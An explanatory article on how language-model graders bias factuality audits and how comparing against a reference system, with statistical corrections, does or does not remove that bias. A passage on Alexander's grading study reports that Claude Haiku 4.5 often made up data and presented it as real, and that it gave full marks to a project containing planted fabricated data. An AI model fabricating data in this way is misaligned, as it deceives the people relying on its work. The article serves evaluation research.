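# Paired comparisons for controlling grader bias in factuality audits of language models

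## What a factuality audit measures and how a grader can be biased

A factuality audit measures how often an AI assistant says false things. An auditor asks the assistant a list of factual questions, marks each answer correct or incorrect, and reports the share of correct answers. People used to do the marking, but now the grader is usually another language model trained on much the same text as the assistant. If both models learned the same mistake, the grader marks it correct. One remedy is to ask a second system the same questions, mark both systems with the same grader, and report only the difference between their scores.

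### How an audit runs

The result of a factuality audit depends heavily on which questions it asks. OpenAI released SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, in late 2024. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut it to 1,000 in *SimpleQA Verified*. They removed near-duplicates (119 of the original questions asked for the founding dates of Colombian municipalities), dropped ambiguous questions and corrected faulty answers. They then removed questions that every leading model got right, and this step alone lowered the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 58.4 to 55.6. The question set for model memory in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) starts from questions that many users have shown interest in, but it too keeps only the hard ones. Wikipedia must support every answer, and the question must include a date if the answer could change. A score of 55 on such a set therefore does not mean that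 the assistant misleads its users 45% of the time.

The way answers are collected affects what an audit measures. Haas and colleagues queried models without tools, because scores were near perfect with tools such as web search. Their audit therefore measures what a model remembers, which can differ a lot from what a search-equipped product tells people. They also used the API, the programming interface for developers. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports that scores obtained this way do not reliably hold for the product that the public uses.

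Haas and colleagues then use OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to grade each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Its instructions are 1,124 words long, and much of that covers borderline cases. An answer that lists several candidates without settling on one counts as not attempted. For numbers, the original SimpleQA instructions required a match to the last significant figure, so an answer of 8,333 UN volunteers was marked incorrect because the recorded figure was 8,282. The revised rule accepts a range around the recorded figure, in this case 8,199 to 8,365. On the same 1,073 questions, the change raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5 to 58.4.

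A short answer can be given a single mark, but a paragraph may mix true and false statements. If nine of its ten statements are true, a strict rule marks the whole answer incorrect, while marking each claim separately makes it 90% correct. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues tested both methods in *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?*. They had a language model corrupt each of 100 correct answers in four steps of increasing severity, then checked whether the graders' scores fell as severity rose. Whole-answer graders reached correlations between −0.62 and −0.74, where −1 would be perfect. Pipelines that compared single claims with the correct answer reached −0.82 to −0.87. When Llama 3.3 70B was used for both methods, the gap narrowed to −0.74 against −0.83. The claim pipeline also used a second model that specialises in detecting contradictions, so splitting the answer into claims may not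 explain the whole difference.

An auditor can report any of several rates, and the choice can change which model ranks higher. In the 2025 results of Haas and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 attempted 35.5% of the questions and got 54.1% of those right, while OpenAI's GPT-4o attempted 97.0% and got 35.5% of those right. As a share of all questions, GPT-4o gave more correct answers (34.4%, against 19.2% for Opus 4) but also more false ones (about 63%, against about 16%).

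### Who does the marking, and with what in hand

Model graders replaced people because of the volume of answers to grade. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) notes that they are cheaper and faster. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) put the cost of a simple model grader at $0.0008 per answer, or $8 for ten thousand. They also needed human labels for 400 answers to check their graders. Two annotators independently looked up the facts for each answer, and a third person settled 44 disagreements.

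A model grader's marks are only useful if they are about right on average. Grader bias is the average amount by which a grader's score for a system exceeds or falls short of the system's true accuracy. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tests models on legal questions, human raters who had the official answers accepted 72.0% of GPT-4o's answers, while the model grader accepted 62.1%, a bias of about minus ten points. The grader and humans agreed on 88.3% of the answers, but nearly all the disagreements were over correct answers that the grader rejected, some for being too unspecific. These made up 10.8% of all answers, while wrong answers that the grader accepted made up only 0.9%.

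How a grader errs depends heavily on what it can consult. A closed-book grader has neither an answer key nor sources and relies on what it learned in training. In *BEATS*, Abhishek, Erickson and Bandopadhyay (2025) had three closed-book graders, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, each score the answers of five models from 1 to 10 for factual accuracy. The five models included all three graders. About 82% of the scores were 7 or higher, but this figure is hard to interpret. Abhishek and colleagues call the factuality scores unreliable, saying that the graders share training-data biases with the models they grade, but they did not measure this. The questions also probe social bias, and many have no settled answer.

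Grading is easier with an answer key, which gives the verified correct answer to each question, because the grader only has to compare two statements for meaning and need not know the subject. In *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), models that had failed to answer a question still graded answers to it accurately once they had the key. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a grader with a key agreed with a human annotator on 98.0% of answers to questions with a single correct answer. But the annotator followed the same guidelines as the grader, so their agreement cannot reveal errors in the key. Feng and colleagues looked for such errors in EVOUNA, an older collection of graded answers. Their annotators looked up the facts themselves without seeing a key, and by their estimate about 30% of the answers marked wrong in EVOUNA were right. An answer key therefore introduces its own bias, mostly towards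 marking right answers wrong.

The third option is to give the grader retrieved sources. FactForm, a grader built by Feng and colleagues, searches Wikipedia using only the question, so that a wrong answer cannot bias the search towards pages that support it. It accepts an answer that matches the key and otherwise consults a short note on the search results. On fresh answers, its balanced error (the average of its error on correct answers and its error on incorrect ones) was 0.077, against 0.112 for the best grader with only the key, but it cost about four times as much per answer. When the note contains nothing relevant, FactForm mostly relies on the model's own knowledge, as a closed-book grader does.

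*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compares the three conditions on the same 500 items. Balanced accuracy (0.5 is chance) was 0.919 with the key, 0.852 with relevant knowledge supplied and 0.645 with neither. Part of the key's advantage is mechanical, since a correct answer simply repeats the key. Closed-book grading is still clearly the least accurate, and it is the only option when nobody has compiled a key and little source material is available.

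### What training overlap does

Training overlap means that the grader's training data contains the facts it is grading, or false versions of them. Whether this helps depends on which version the data contains. Four questions about an imaginary town called Orsund illustrate this.

Encyclopedias, newspapers and travel sites all give 1931 as the year the Orsund Bridge opened. The grader accepts 1931 and rejects 1913, as a well-read person would, and it can do so only because of the overlap. It may not need to be able to supply the date itself. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught invented facts to eight open models and found that the models learned to check a statement of a fact before they could supply the fact themselves.

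An audit might ask who designed a certain bridge. The town archive shows that Holt, an assistant to the famous architect Tessen, drew the plans, but guidebooks have credited Tessen for decades and thousands of web pages repeat the story. A grader that learned this story accepts "Tessen" and rejects "Holt". A language model that learned from the same pages will probably also answer "Tessen", and its wrong answer will be marked correct.

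Suppose Orsund elects a new mayor after the grader's training data ends. The grader will take a point from an assistant with newer data that names her and give one to an assistant with outdated data that names her predecessor. Outdated answers are common. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) found that models without access to sources often applied superseded rules to questions about German statutes that had changed after the models were trained. Training the grader on more recent data does not fully solve the problem. When Davidson and colleagues trained models on one answer and later on its replacement, the models accepted both as correct. A grader with this flaw would accept both the new mayor and the old one.

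A grader might be asked to check a claim about how many passengers the Orsund ferry carried in 1954, when nothing in its training data bears on the question. Ideally it would abstain, but Davidson and colleagues observed that small models that decline to answer such questions still give a verdict when someone proposes an answer. The grader can only judge whether the number is plausible for a ferry, so it would reject forty million but accept forty thousand or any other reasonable-looking number, true or false. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), which covers the general quality of answers and not only facts, also reports that model graders give generous ratings without an answer key, because most answers look strong in isolation.

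The questions about the designer, the mayor and the ferry are blind spots, meaning questions on which the grader holds a false belief or no belief. A blind spot is shared when a graded system errs in the same way as the grader, like the assistant that says Tessen. The grader's belief in the legend raises that assistant's score and lowers the score of an assistant that has read the archive. The same grader's bias can therefore differ between systems.

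### Grading two systems instead of one

The auditor can also give the same questions to a reference system, B, and have the same grader score its answers. The paired difference is the score of the assistant under audit, A, minus B's score. If the grader is ten points too strict with both systems, the difference is unaffected, but if it is ten points too strict with A alone, the difference is ten points too low.

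The auditor can run the grader on a pair in two ways. In separate grading, the grader marks each answer alone and the auditor then subtracts the scores. In side-by-side grading, the grader sees both answers at once and picks the better one. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* points out that seeing a second answer can curb the grader's tendency to call everything good. But side-by-side grading also adds an error, because the order of the answers sways the verdict. The study in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* avoided this by scoring each response in its own prompt.

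The bigger trouble for an audit is that side-by-side grading measures something else. If A says the ferry carried 40,000 people and B says 45,000, when the truth is 12,000, the grader still prefers one of them and nobody learns that both were wrong. Separate grading keeps that information. It puts every question into one of four boxes, here with invented counts for an audit of 1,000 questions:

| Grader's marks | Questions | Effect on A's score minus B's |
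|---|---|---|
| A right, B right | 520 | none |
| A right, B wrong | 130 | +13 points |
| A wrong, B right | 70 | −7 points |
| A wrong, B wrong | 280 | none |

A scores 65% and B scores 59%. The difference of 6 points comes entirely from the 200 questions on which the marks differ.

The grader may mark an answer wrongly and so put a question in the wrong row. Suppose the grader wrongly accepts Tessen as the designer. If both systems name Tessen, the question goes in the top row instead of the bottom one, and the difference between their scores is unchanged. If A names Tessen and B correctly names Holt, the question goes in the second row instead of the third. A gains a point it should have lost and B loses one it should have had, so the difference is off by two questions. On the ferry question, A might give the true figure and B a plausible wrong one. If the grader passes both, the marks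 miss a real difference between the systems.

Most work on model graders, including *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), uses "reference" to mean the answer key. *GPBam* (2026), a German law exam benchmark, also uses it this way: its "reference solutions" are model answers to the cases. Other papers call the answer key a "gold answer" or "gold target". A reference system, however, is a second model that makes errors of its own and whose answers nobody has verified. Agreement between A and B is therefore weak evidence that either is right, and a lead of 6 points is as compatible with true accuracies of 65% and 59% as with 25% and 19%.

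An auditor who reports only the paired difference therefore gives up an estimate of how often the assistant is wrong, in the hope of getting a comparison that the grader's errors do not distort. Whether this is worthwhile depends on which part of the grader's bias the subtraction removes.

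## Theory: when subtracting a reference system's score removes grader bias

Subtracting the reference system's score removes any grader bias that affects both systems' scores equally. Writing out what determines a mark shows which biases these are. Epidemiologists had already worked out this algebra to compare disease rates measured with imperfect tests.

### Marks on a scale

Suppose a grader gives each answer a mark out of 100. The simplest model of that mark is a sum:

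mark = true quality + grader severity + question difficulty + interaction

True quality is the average mark the system's answers deserve. Severity is what the grader adds to or takes from every system's marks, so it is negative for a strict grader. Difficulty is how much a particular question raises or lowers both systems' marks. The interaction is what the grader adds to or takes from only one system's marks, for instance because the grader has learned the same falsehoods as that system. Marks also contain random noise, which averages out over many questions.

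Suppose A's answers deserve 70 and B's deserve 60. The grader is 20 points too strict, a question about medieval harbour dues in Orsund lowers both scores by 10 points, and the grader gives A 5 extra points for its writing style. A gets 45 and B gets 30. Subtracting B's score from A's removes the effects of severity and difficulty, but the difference is 15 points instead of 10 because the 5-point interaction remains. If the grader had rewarded both styles equally, the subtraction would have removed that reward too.

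Model graders can be much harsher than human ones. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026), seven models marked student projects that human teaching assistants had already marked. The students had analysed a dataset and written a paper about it, so this was not a factuality task. On the parts of the marking scheme that both used, worth 100 points, the models' average marks were between 6.3 and 48.1 points below the assistants'. The mildest grader was Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, which marked only 50 of the 56 projects, and the harshest was OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. GPT-6 Sol's average absolute error was also 48.1 points, so it must have marked practically every project lower than the assistants did.

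A severe grader can still be good at comparing. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the projects 41 points too low, but its marks had the highest correlation with the assistants' marks (0.74). Haiku 4.5's marks were the closest on average but had the lowest correlation (0.46), so choosing the grader with the smallest average bias would have meant choosing the worst one for telling good projects from bad ones.

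A few words in the prompt can change how severely a model grades. Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, tested many models and prompts on a computer vision exam that 570 students had taken. With a neutral prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave on average 4.45 points too few out of 35. A lenient prompt removed this bias and nearly halved the model's error. On a second exam, with about 65 points, the lenient prompt made the same model 7.94 points too generous. Two human graders of the vision exam also differed from each other by 2.61 points on average. An auditor therefore has to use the same grader, version and prompt for both systems, because subtracting the scores does not remove the bias if the systems were graded with different severity.

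Alexander's main experiment also contains an interaction between grader and writer. The seven models each wrote projects and graded everyone's first drafts. If the graders had differed only in severity, the gap between the harshest and the most generous would have been the same for every writer. It was 10 points for the projects of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 Flash and 54 points for those of Haiku 4.5. Part of the difference is a floor effect, since most of GLM-5.3 Flash's projects failed to run and harsh graders had few marks to deduct. But Haiku 4.5 also often made up data and presented them as real, which should have scored zero under the rules. GPT-6 Sol gave Haiku 4.5's first drafts 0% on average, while Haiku 4.5 gave them 54%. When Alexander planted made-up data in a good project, the six other graders gave it zero and Haiku 4.5 gave it 100%. Subtracting another writer's score would not have removed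 this error, because the other writers seldom made up data for Haiku 4.5 to overlook.

Subtraction also fails when scores reach the ends of the scale. Habibullah and colleagues tried a prompt that told graders to award the minimum defensible score and never to give partial credit. Two open models then gave students 0.00 points on average, so the difference between any two students was zero, whatever they had written. This matters for factuality audits because a right-or-wrong mark is always at one end of the scale.

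### Right-or-wrong marks

A grader can't take 20 points off an answer that it can only mark right or wrong. A strict grader errs by rejecting correct answers, which lowers the score more for the system that has more of them. A lenient grader errs by accepting incorrect answers, which raises the weaker system's score more. So even a grader that treats both systems alike can bias their scores by different amounts.

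Two rates describe such a grader. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that it accepts, and specificity is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. The answers it accepts are then a mixture: correct ones, which make up sensitivity × true accuracy of the total, and incorrect ones, which make up (1 − specificity) × (1 − true accuracy). Adding the two and collecting terms gives the equation that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*:

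judged accuracy = (1 − specificity) + J × true accuracy

Here J is Youden's J, sensitivity plus specificity minus one. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a grader that accepts correct and incorrect answers equally often. Under this equation, a system that is always wrong scores 1 − specificity, and each additional point of true accuracy adds J points.

Take a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, so that J is 0.6. It marks two systems with true accuracies of 0.80 and 0.70 on 1,000 questions:

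| | A | B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 800 | 700 | 100 |
| Correct answers that the grader accepts | 720 | 630 | 90 |
| Incorrect answers that the grader accepts | 60 | 90 | −30 |
| All answers that the grader accepts | 780 | 720 | 60 |

The judged accuracies are 0.78 and 0.72, so the grader's errors have cut A's lead from ten points to six. A has 100 more correct answers than B, but the grader rejects 10 of them. B has 100 more incorrect answers than A, and the grader accepts 30 of them. Together, these errors reduce A's lead by 40 answers.

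The same thing happens with any pair of accuracies, as long as the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity for both systems. Subtracting B's equation from A's cancels the term 1 − specificity, and what remains, as Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, is

measured difference = J × true difference

If J is positive, the better system scores higher, but its lead is smaller than the true difference in accuracy unless the grader is perfect. If J is zero, the two systems tie regardless of their accuracies. If J is negative, the grader accepts incorrect answers more readily than correct ones, so the worse system scores higher.

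How much a lead shrinks depends on the information the grader has. Because J is twice the balanced accuracy minus one, the balanced accuracies in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* give a J of about 0.84 with an answer key, 0.70 with relevant knowledge supplied and 0.29 with neither. If the grader's error rates are the same for both systems, a true lead of ten points would shrink to 8.4, 7.0 and 2.9 points, respectively. A closed-book grader may therefore rank the systems correctly but make a large gap look like a near tie.

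J also varies with the subject. Fiedler had graders check models' reasoning on multiple-choice exam questions, with the final answers removed. When Google's Gemma 4 31B graded Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, J was 0.67 in mathematics and 0.43 in engineering. If those values held for both systems in an audit, a measured lead of six points would correspond to a true lead of about nine points in mathematics and fourteen in engineering. Differences in measured leads across subjects may therefore reflect how well the grader judges each subject rather than how the systems perform.

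### Why ratios do not survive

Some audits report a ratio instead of a difference. In the example above, A is wrong on 20% of questions and B on 30%, so A makes 33% fewer errors. The grader finds error rates of 22% and 28%, from which the auditor would conclude that A makes 21% fewer errors. The reason is that the grader counts some correct answers as errors:

judged error rate = (1 − sensitivity) + J × true error rate

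Subtracting one system's score from the other's cancels the term 1 − sensitivity, but dividing the scores leaves it in, which adds ten points to both the numerator and the denominator and makes the two systems look more alike.

There are two exceptions. If the grader accepts every correct answer, sensitivity is 1, the extra term disappears and the ratio of error rates is right. If it rejects every incorrect answer, specificity is 1 and the ratio of accuracies is right. The grader in *Beyond Case Law*, the legal benchmark, came close to the second case. It accepted about 3% of GPT-4o's incorrect answers and 85% of its correct ones. If it had the same error rates for a weaker system that was right 40% of the time, against GPT-4o's 72%, it would score the two at 36% and 62%. GPT-4o's measured accuracy would be 1.7 times the other system's, close to the true 1.8, but it would appear to make only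 41% fewer errors, when the true figure is 53%.

### The general identity

Equal error rates are an assumption, and the comparison can be written without it. For any system,

bias = (1 − specificity) × (1 − true accuracy) − (1 − sensitivity) × true accuracy

The first product is the credit that the system gets for incorrect answers, and the second is the credit that it loses on correct ones. Since each judged accuracy is the true accuracy plus this bias, it follows that

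error in the measured difference = bias for A − bias for B

Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, uses this identity to argue that a grader's overall accuracy does not show that a comparison is accurate, because it pools the errors on both systems and the comparison depends on how those errors differ. Crayton also points out that equal error rates do not imply equal bias. In the example with accuracies of 0.80 and 0.70, the bias is −2 points for A and +2 points for B, so the measured difference is 4 points too small. The legal grader is about 10 points too strict with GPT-4o and would be about 4 points too strict with the weaker system, so a true GPT-4o lead of 32 points would be measured as 26.

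Subtracting a reference system's score fully removes grader bias only when the bias is equal for both systems. If an imperfect grader has the same error rates on both, this happens only when the systems are equally accurate, so there is no difference to measure. Otherwise, the measured difference is usually smaller than the true one. If the error rates differ, for instance because the grader and one system have learned the same falsehoods, the measured difference can be too large or too small.

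The bias formula also shows that when most answers are incorrect, a drop in the grader's specificity changes the score more than an equal drop in its sensitivity. If a system is right 30% of the time, five points less specificity raise its score by 3.5 points, because lower specificity affects the 70% of answers that are incorrect. Five points less sensitivity lower the score by only 1.5 points. *The Effects of Misclassification on the Bias*, a study of medical screening, likewise attributes most of the bias in a difference between two proportions to false positives, and in particular to the gap between the two groups' false-positive rates.

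The identity comes from medicine. Gullen, Bearman and Johnson describe the original problem, in which an epidemiologist wants to compare disease rates in two communities but the survey misses some sick people and counts some healthy people as sick. In a factuality audit, correct answers correspond to the sick people and the grader to the diagnostic test. Crayton traces the algebra to Irwin Bross, who published on misclassification in two-by-two tables in 1954, and to a 1977 paper by Kenneth Copeland and colleagues on relative risk. Bross also investigated how much such errors reduce statistical power, since a smaller difference is harder to detect.

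### Undoing the shrinkage

If the auditor knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity, the shrinkage is easy to reverse. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), where they show that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. Their formula solves the equation for judged accuracy backwards:

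true accuracy = (judged accuracy + specificity − 1) / J

This gives (0.78 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 0.80 for A and (0.72 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 0.70 for B. If the error rates are the same for both systems, the auditor can skip these separate corrections and divide the measured difference by J, which gives 0.06 / 0.6 = 0.10.

The correction requires measuring the two rates on a labelled sample, a set of answers whose correctness people have established independently of the grader. Lee and colleagues simulated the grader from the example, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. In each run, the grader marked 1,000 answers, and they estimated its error rates from a labelled sample of 200. They did 10,000 runs for each of 21 true accuracies. The ordinary 95% confidence interval around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values where the grader's two kinds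 of error cancelled. The interval around the corrected score contained it about 95% of the time.

Lee and colleagues show that the correction works even when the labelled answers and the audited answers differ in average accuracy, provided that the grader's verdict depends only on whether an answer is correct. This is a strong assumption for a comparison, because an auditor who measures J on B's answers and applies it to A's is assuming that the grader makes the same mistakes with both. Fiedler shows that any mismatch is multiplied by 1/J in the corrected difference, so it distorts the result most when the grader is poor, and reports real comparisons in which the result had the wrong sign.

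When J is close to zero, the correction helps little even with the right rates. Dividing by a J of 0.05 turns one percentage point of random error into twenty, and the result may fall outside the range from 0 to 1.

### The gain in precision

Pairing also reduces error from the choice of questions, which is separate from grader bias. Some questions are hard for every system, so if A and B answered different questions, A might score higher just because it got an easier set by chance. When both answer the same questions, differences in difficulty largely cancel.

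Suppose the judged accuracies of 78% and 72% come from 1,000 questions on which the grader marks both systems right 650 times, only A right 130 times, only B right 70 times and neither right 150 times. On each question, A's mark minus B's is +1, −1 or 0. The average difference is (130 − 70) / 1,000 = 0.06. The variance of a single difference is (130 + 70) / 1,000 − 0.06², or 0.1964. Dividing by 1,000 and taking the square root gives the average difference a standard error of 0.014.

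For two independent samples of 1,000 questions, the variances of the two scores add up to 0.78 × 0.22 + 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.3732, which gives a standard error of 0.019. The 95% confidence interval for the lead would run from 2.2 to 9.8 points, while the paired interval runs from 3.3 to 8.7. An auditor with independent samples would need about 1,900 questions per system to match the paired design.

For a given lead, only the 200 questions on which the marks differ affect the paired standard error. If the systems scored 65% and 59%, with the same 130 questions favoring the first and 70 favoring the second, the paired standard error would still be 0.014, while the standard error that treats the scores as independent would rise to 0.022. Pairing therefore reduces the standard error most when the two systems mostly succeed and fail on the same questions.

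The usual significance test for such data is McNemar's test, from McNemar's *Note on the sampling error of the difference between correlated proportions* (1947). It excludes the 800 questions on which the marks agree. If neither system had an advantage, each of the other 200 would be as likely to favour A as B, like 200 tosses of a fair coin. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two counts divided by their sum: (130 − 70)² / 200 = 18. By chance, values above 3.84 occur 5% of the time, and values of 18 or more occur less than once in ten thousand times.

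This test compares the grader's marks rather than the systems' true accuracy. It is still valid if the grader's error rates are the same for both systems and J is above zero, because the measured difference is then zero exactly when the true difference is zero. If the error rates differ, two equally accurate systems can produce a highly significant result. Adding questions makes this worse because it shrinks the standard error without reducing the bias, which makes the auditor more confident in a wrong estimate.

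Correcting for J makes the estimated difference less precise. Fiedler's formula divides the paired standard error by J and adds the uncertainty in J. In the example, the division gives 0.014 / 0.6 = 0.023. If the auditor estimated J from 100 correct and 100 incorrect labelled answers, including the uncertainty in J raises the standard error to 0.025. The corrected lead is then ten points, with a 95% interval from about 5 to 15.

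These figures assume that the questions are independent, but often they are not. Whether a system has learned a good list of Colombian founding dates largely determines how it does on the original SimpleQA's 119 questions about them, so these questions carry much less information than 119 unrelated ones. For groups of equal size, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of questions in a group and r is the correlation between the differences within it. If the 1,000 questions consist of 100 groups of ten and r is 0.2, the factor is 2.8. The standard error then rises from 0.014 to 0.023, and the interval for the measured lead widens to between 1.4 and 10.6 points.

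Real groups are rarely equal in size, but resampling can handle this. Crayton compared models' answers under different prompts, using 300 matched cases from only 112 questions, because several models had answered the same questions. To get a confidence interval, Crayton drew whole questions at random with replacement, kept all the matched answers to each question together, and recomputed the difference. Crayton repeated this 2,000 times and took the interval from the spread of the results. An auditor comparing two systems can resample topics in the same way. All the questions about the Orsund Bridge would form one group, because a single false story about the bridge can cause errors in the answers to all of them.

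## Theory: errors the grader shares with one system or both

A closed-book grader may share more falsehoods with one system than with the other. A simple model of such a grader gives the exact error this causes in the paired difference. The derivation below does not come from any of the works cited, so it starts with its assumptions.

### A grader that marks by its own beliefs

Suppose that every question has one correct answer and that the grader holds one belief about what that answer is, which may be false. The grader accepts an answer if it matches that belief and rejects it otherwise. It never misreads an answer, and it ignores style, length and which system wrote the answer.

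Let w be the share of questions on which the grader's belief is false. On those questions, let s be the rate at which a system gives the grader's false answer and c the rate at which it gives the correct one. Any remaining answers are wrong in some other way. On all other questions the grader's belief is true, so its marks are right. If a is the system's accuracy on these, then

true accuracy = (1 − w) × a + w × c

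judged accuracy = (1 − w) × a + w × s

The grader's bias for the system is judged accuracy minus true accuracy, or w × (s − c). The system gains credit for every falsehood it shares with the grader and loses credit for every correct answer that contradicts one. Subtracting B's bias from A's gives

error in the measured difference = w × [(sA − sB) − (cA − cB)]

On questions the grader gets wrong, the audit measures how much more often A repeats the grader's falsehoods than B does, when it should measure how much more often A is right than B.

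Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used one model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the key for grading other models. Each grader overrated less accurate models because it marked the wrong answers they shared with it as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers as wrong whenever its own answer was wrong.

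Since s − c lies between −1 and 1, the bias for each system lies between −w and w, and the error in the difference cannot exceed 2w in either direction. The error reaches 2w if, on every question the grader has wrong, A gives the grader's answer and B gives the correct one. A measured lead of more than 2w therefore always has the right sign.

This guarantee is rarely useful, because w is the grader's own error rate on the audit's questions. A 6-point lead is guaranteed to be real only if the grader is wrong on fewer than 3% of them. If GPT-4o graded SimpleQA Verified without an answer key, its error rate of about 63% on that set would put the bound at about 126 points.

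*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) derives a similar limit without modelling the grader's beliefs. If the grader's marks are right on a share r of a system's answers, its bias for that system can be as large as 1 − r in either direction. Without further assumptions, such a grader can reliably rank two systems only if their true accuracies differ by more than 2 × (1 − r). The best models often differ by only a few points, so to rank them reliably, the grader's marks would have to be right on more than 99% of each one's answers.

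Real graders are less consistent than the model assumes. Suppose a grader accepts 95% of the answers that match its belief and 15% of those that don't, whichever system wrote them. The measured difference is then multiplied by 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.8. Any imperfect grader causes this kind of shrinkage, which applies in addition to the shared-error term and does not change the sign of the difference. The model does not cover questions where the grader has no belief, such as the one about the Orsund ferry, or graders that drop their belief when they read a persuasive answer.

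### Who shares the falsehood

The question about the Orsund Bridge shows what can happen on a single question. The grader believes that Tessen designed the bridge, but the designer was Holt. Each system may say Tessen, Holt or some other name. The table gives the error in A's mark minus B's, compared with what a perfect grader would have found:

| | B says Tessen | B says Holt | B says another name |
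|---|---|---|---|
| A says Tessen | 0 | +2 | +1 |
| A says Holt | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| A says another name | −1 | +1 | 0 |

When both systems say Tessen, the comparison between them is unaffected, but the marks are the same as if both had answered correctly. The audit therefore can't detect a false story that every model repeats.

The error is two points when the grader shares the falsehood with one system and the other system answers correctly. If the other system names a third architect instead, the grader correctly rejects that answer, and the error is one point.

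The grader may also make a mistake that neither system shares. Then neither system answers Tessen, both values of s are zero, and the error is −w × (cA − cB). The system that is right more often has more correct answers marked wrong. If w is 0.2 and A and B are right on 70% and 50% of these questions, A's measured lead is 4 percentage points too small.

The formula contains only averages, so errors can also cancel between questions. Suppose A repeats the legend about the bridge, B repeats a different legend about the town hall, and each is right where the other is wrong. If the grader treats both legends as true, the errors of +2 and −2 cancel in the total. This requires the two systems to have the same value of s − c, but not to repeat the same falsehoods. An auditor who reported bridges and town halls separately would get both differences wrong, in opposite directions.

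### A lead in the wrong direction

Take an audit of 1,000 questions in which the grader is wrong on 200, so w is 0.2. On those 200 questions, A gives the grader's false answer 60% of the time and the correct answer 20% of the time. B gives the false answer 30% of the time and the correct answer 40% of the time. On the other 800, both systems are right 75% of the time:

| | A | B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
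| Correct answers where the grader is right | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| Correct answers where the grader is wrong | 40 | 80 | −40 |
| All correct answers | 640 | 680 | −40 |
| False answers that match the grader's belief | 120 | 60 | +60 |
| All answers that the grader accepts | 720 | 660 | +60 |

A is 4 points less accurate than B but scores 6 points higher. The formula gives the same 10-point error: 0.2 × [(0.6 − 0.3) − (0.2 − 0.4)] = 0.10. Six of those points arise because A shares more of the grader's falsehoods, and four because B gives more correct answers that the grader rejects.

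Dividing by Youden's J makes this worse. On B's answers, the grader has a sensitivity of 0.88 and a specificity of 0.81, so J is 0.69. An auditor who divided A's 6-point lead by this J would raise it to nearly 9 points, and could not turn it into a deficit because J is positive.

Asking more questions does not help either. If the marks differ on 20% of the questions, an audit of 50 questions gives a 95% confidence interval from −6.3 to 18.3 points, which contains the true value of −4. The interval narrows to 3.3 to 8.7 with 1,000 questions and to 5.1 to 6.9 with 10,000, both of which exclude the true value.

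In the most extreme case, the grader reverses a whole ranking. Dorner and colleagues consider questions with two possible answers and a grader weaker than every system it marks, meaning that each system is right wherever the grader is right. The systems then differ only on questions the grader gets wrong. On those questions, any answer that differs from the grader's is correct, but the grader marks it wrong, so each additional correct answer lowers a system's score by a point.

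The effect also occurs with real systems, which don't fit this pattern exactly. Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B's answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to grade the ten models with the highest scores on Stanford's HELM leaderboard in July 2024. Llama 3 70B answered 79% of the questions correctly. The resulting ranking was very different from the true one, though not a full reversal of it.

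### Choosing the reference system

The paired difference is right only if B's value of s − c is close to A's. This is a different requirement from B being accurate or independent of the grader. It also rules out using the grader as the reference system, because a model that marks its own answers by its own beliefs accepts all of them and scores 100%.

The more independent and accurate the source an assistant is compared with, the more the grader understates the source's lead. This affects an auditor who might choose a human-written source, such as an encyclopaedia, in the hope that its errors are unrelated to those of any model. Suppose the encyclopaedia is right on 95% of the questions where the grader is right. Where the grader is wrong, the encyclopaedia is right 90% of the time and gives the grader's false answer 5% of the time. With w at 0.2, the encyclopaedia's true accuracy is 94%,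 but the grader scores it at 77%. System A from the example has a true accuracy of 64% and scores 72%, so the grader measures a 30-point gap as 5 points. If people have verified the source's answers, the auditor should use them as an answer key instead.

Human authorship does not guarantee independence either. People wrote the Orsund guidebooks, and the models learned about Tessen from them. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) examines a related practice, in which researchers estimate the errors that several graders share by comparing their marks with an external reference set. Existing methods assume that the set's errors are unrelated to the graders' shared error. If the people who built the set share the graders' biases, the estimate is wrong and nothing in the results reveals it. The paper proposes a formula for measuring this overlap,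 but every real panel of graders tested failed the preliminary check of the formula's assumptions.

A predecessor of A from the same developer is a more natural match, because the two versions probably learned from much of the same data. In regressions by Kim and colleagues, when two models were both wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company. The difference was 6.6 percentage points on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, and 2.2 points on HELM. Subtraction removes the grader's bias towards any errors that A shares with its predecessor.

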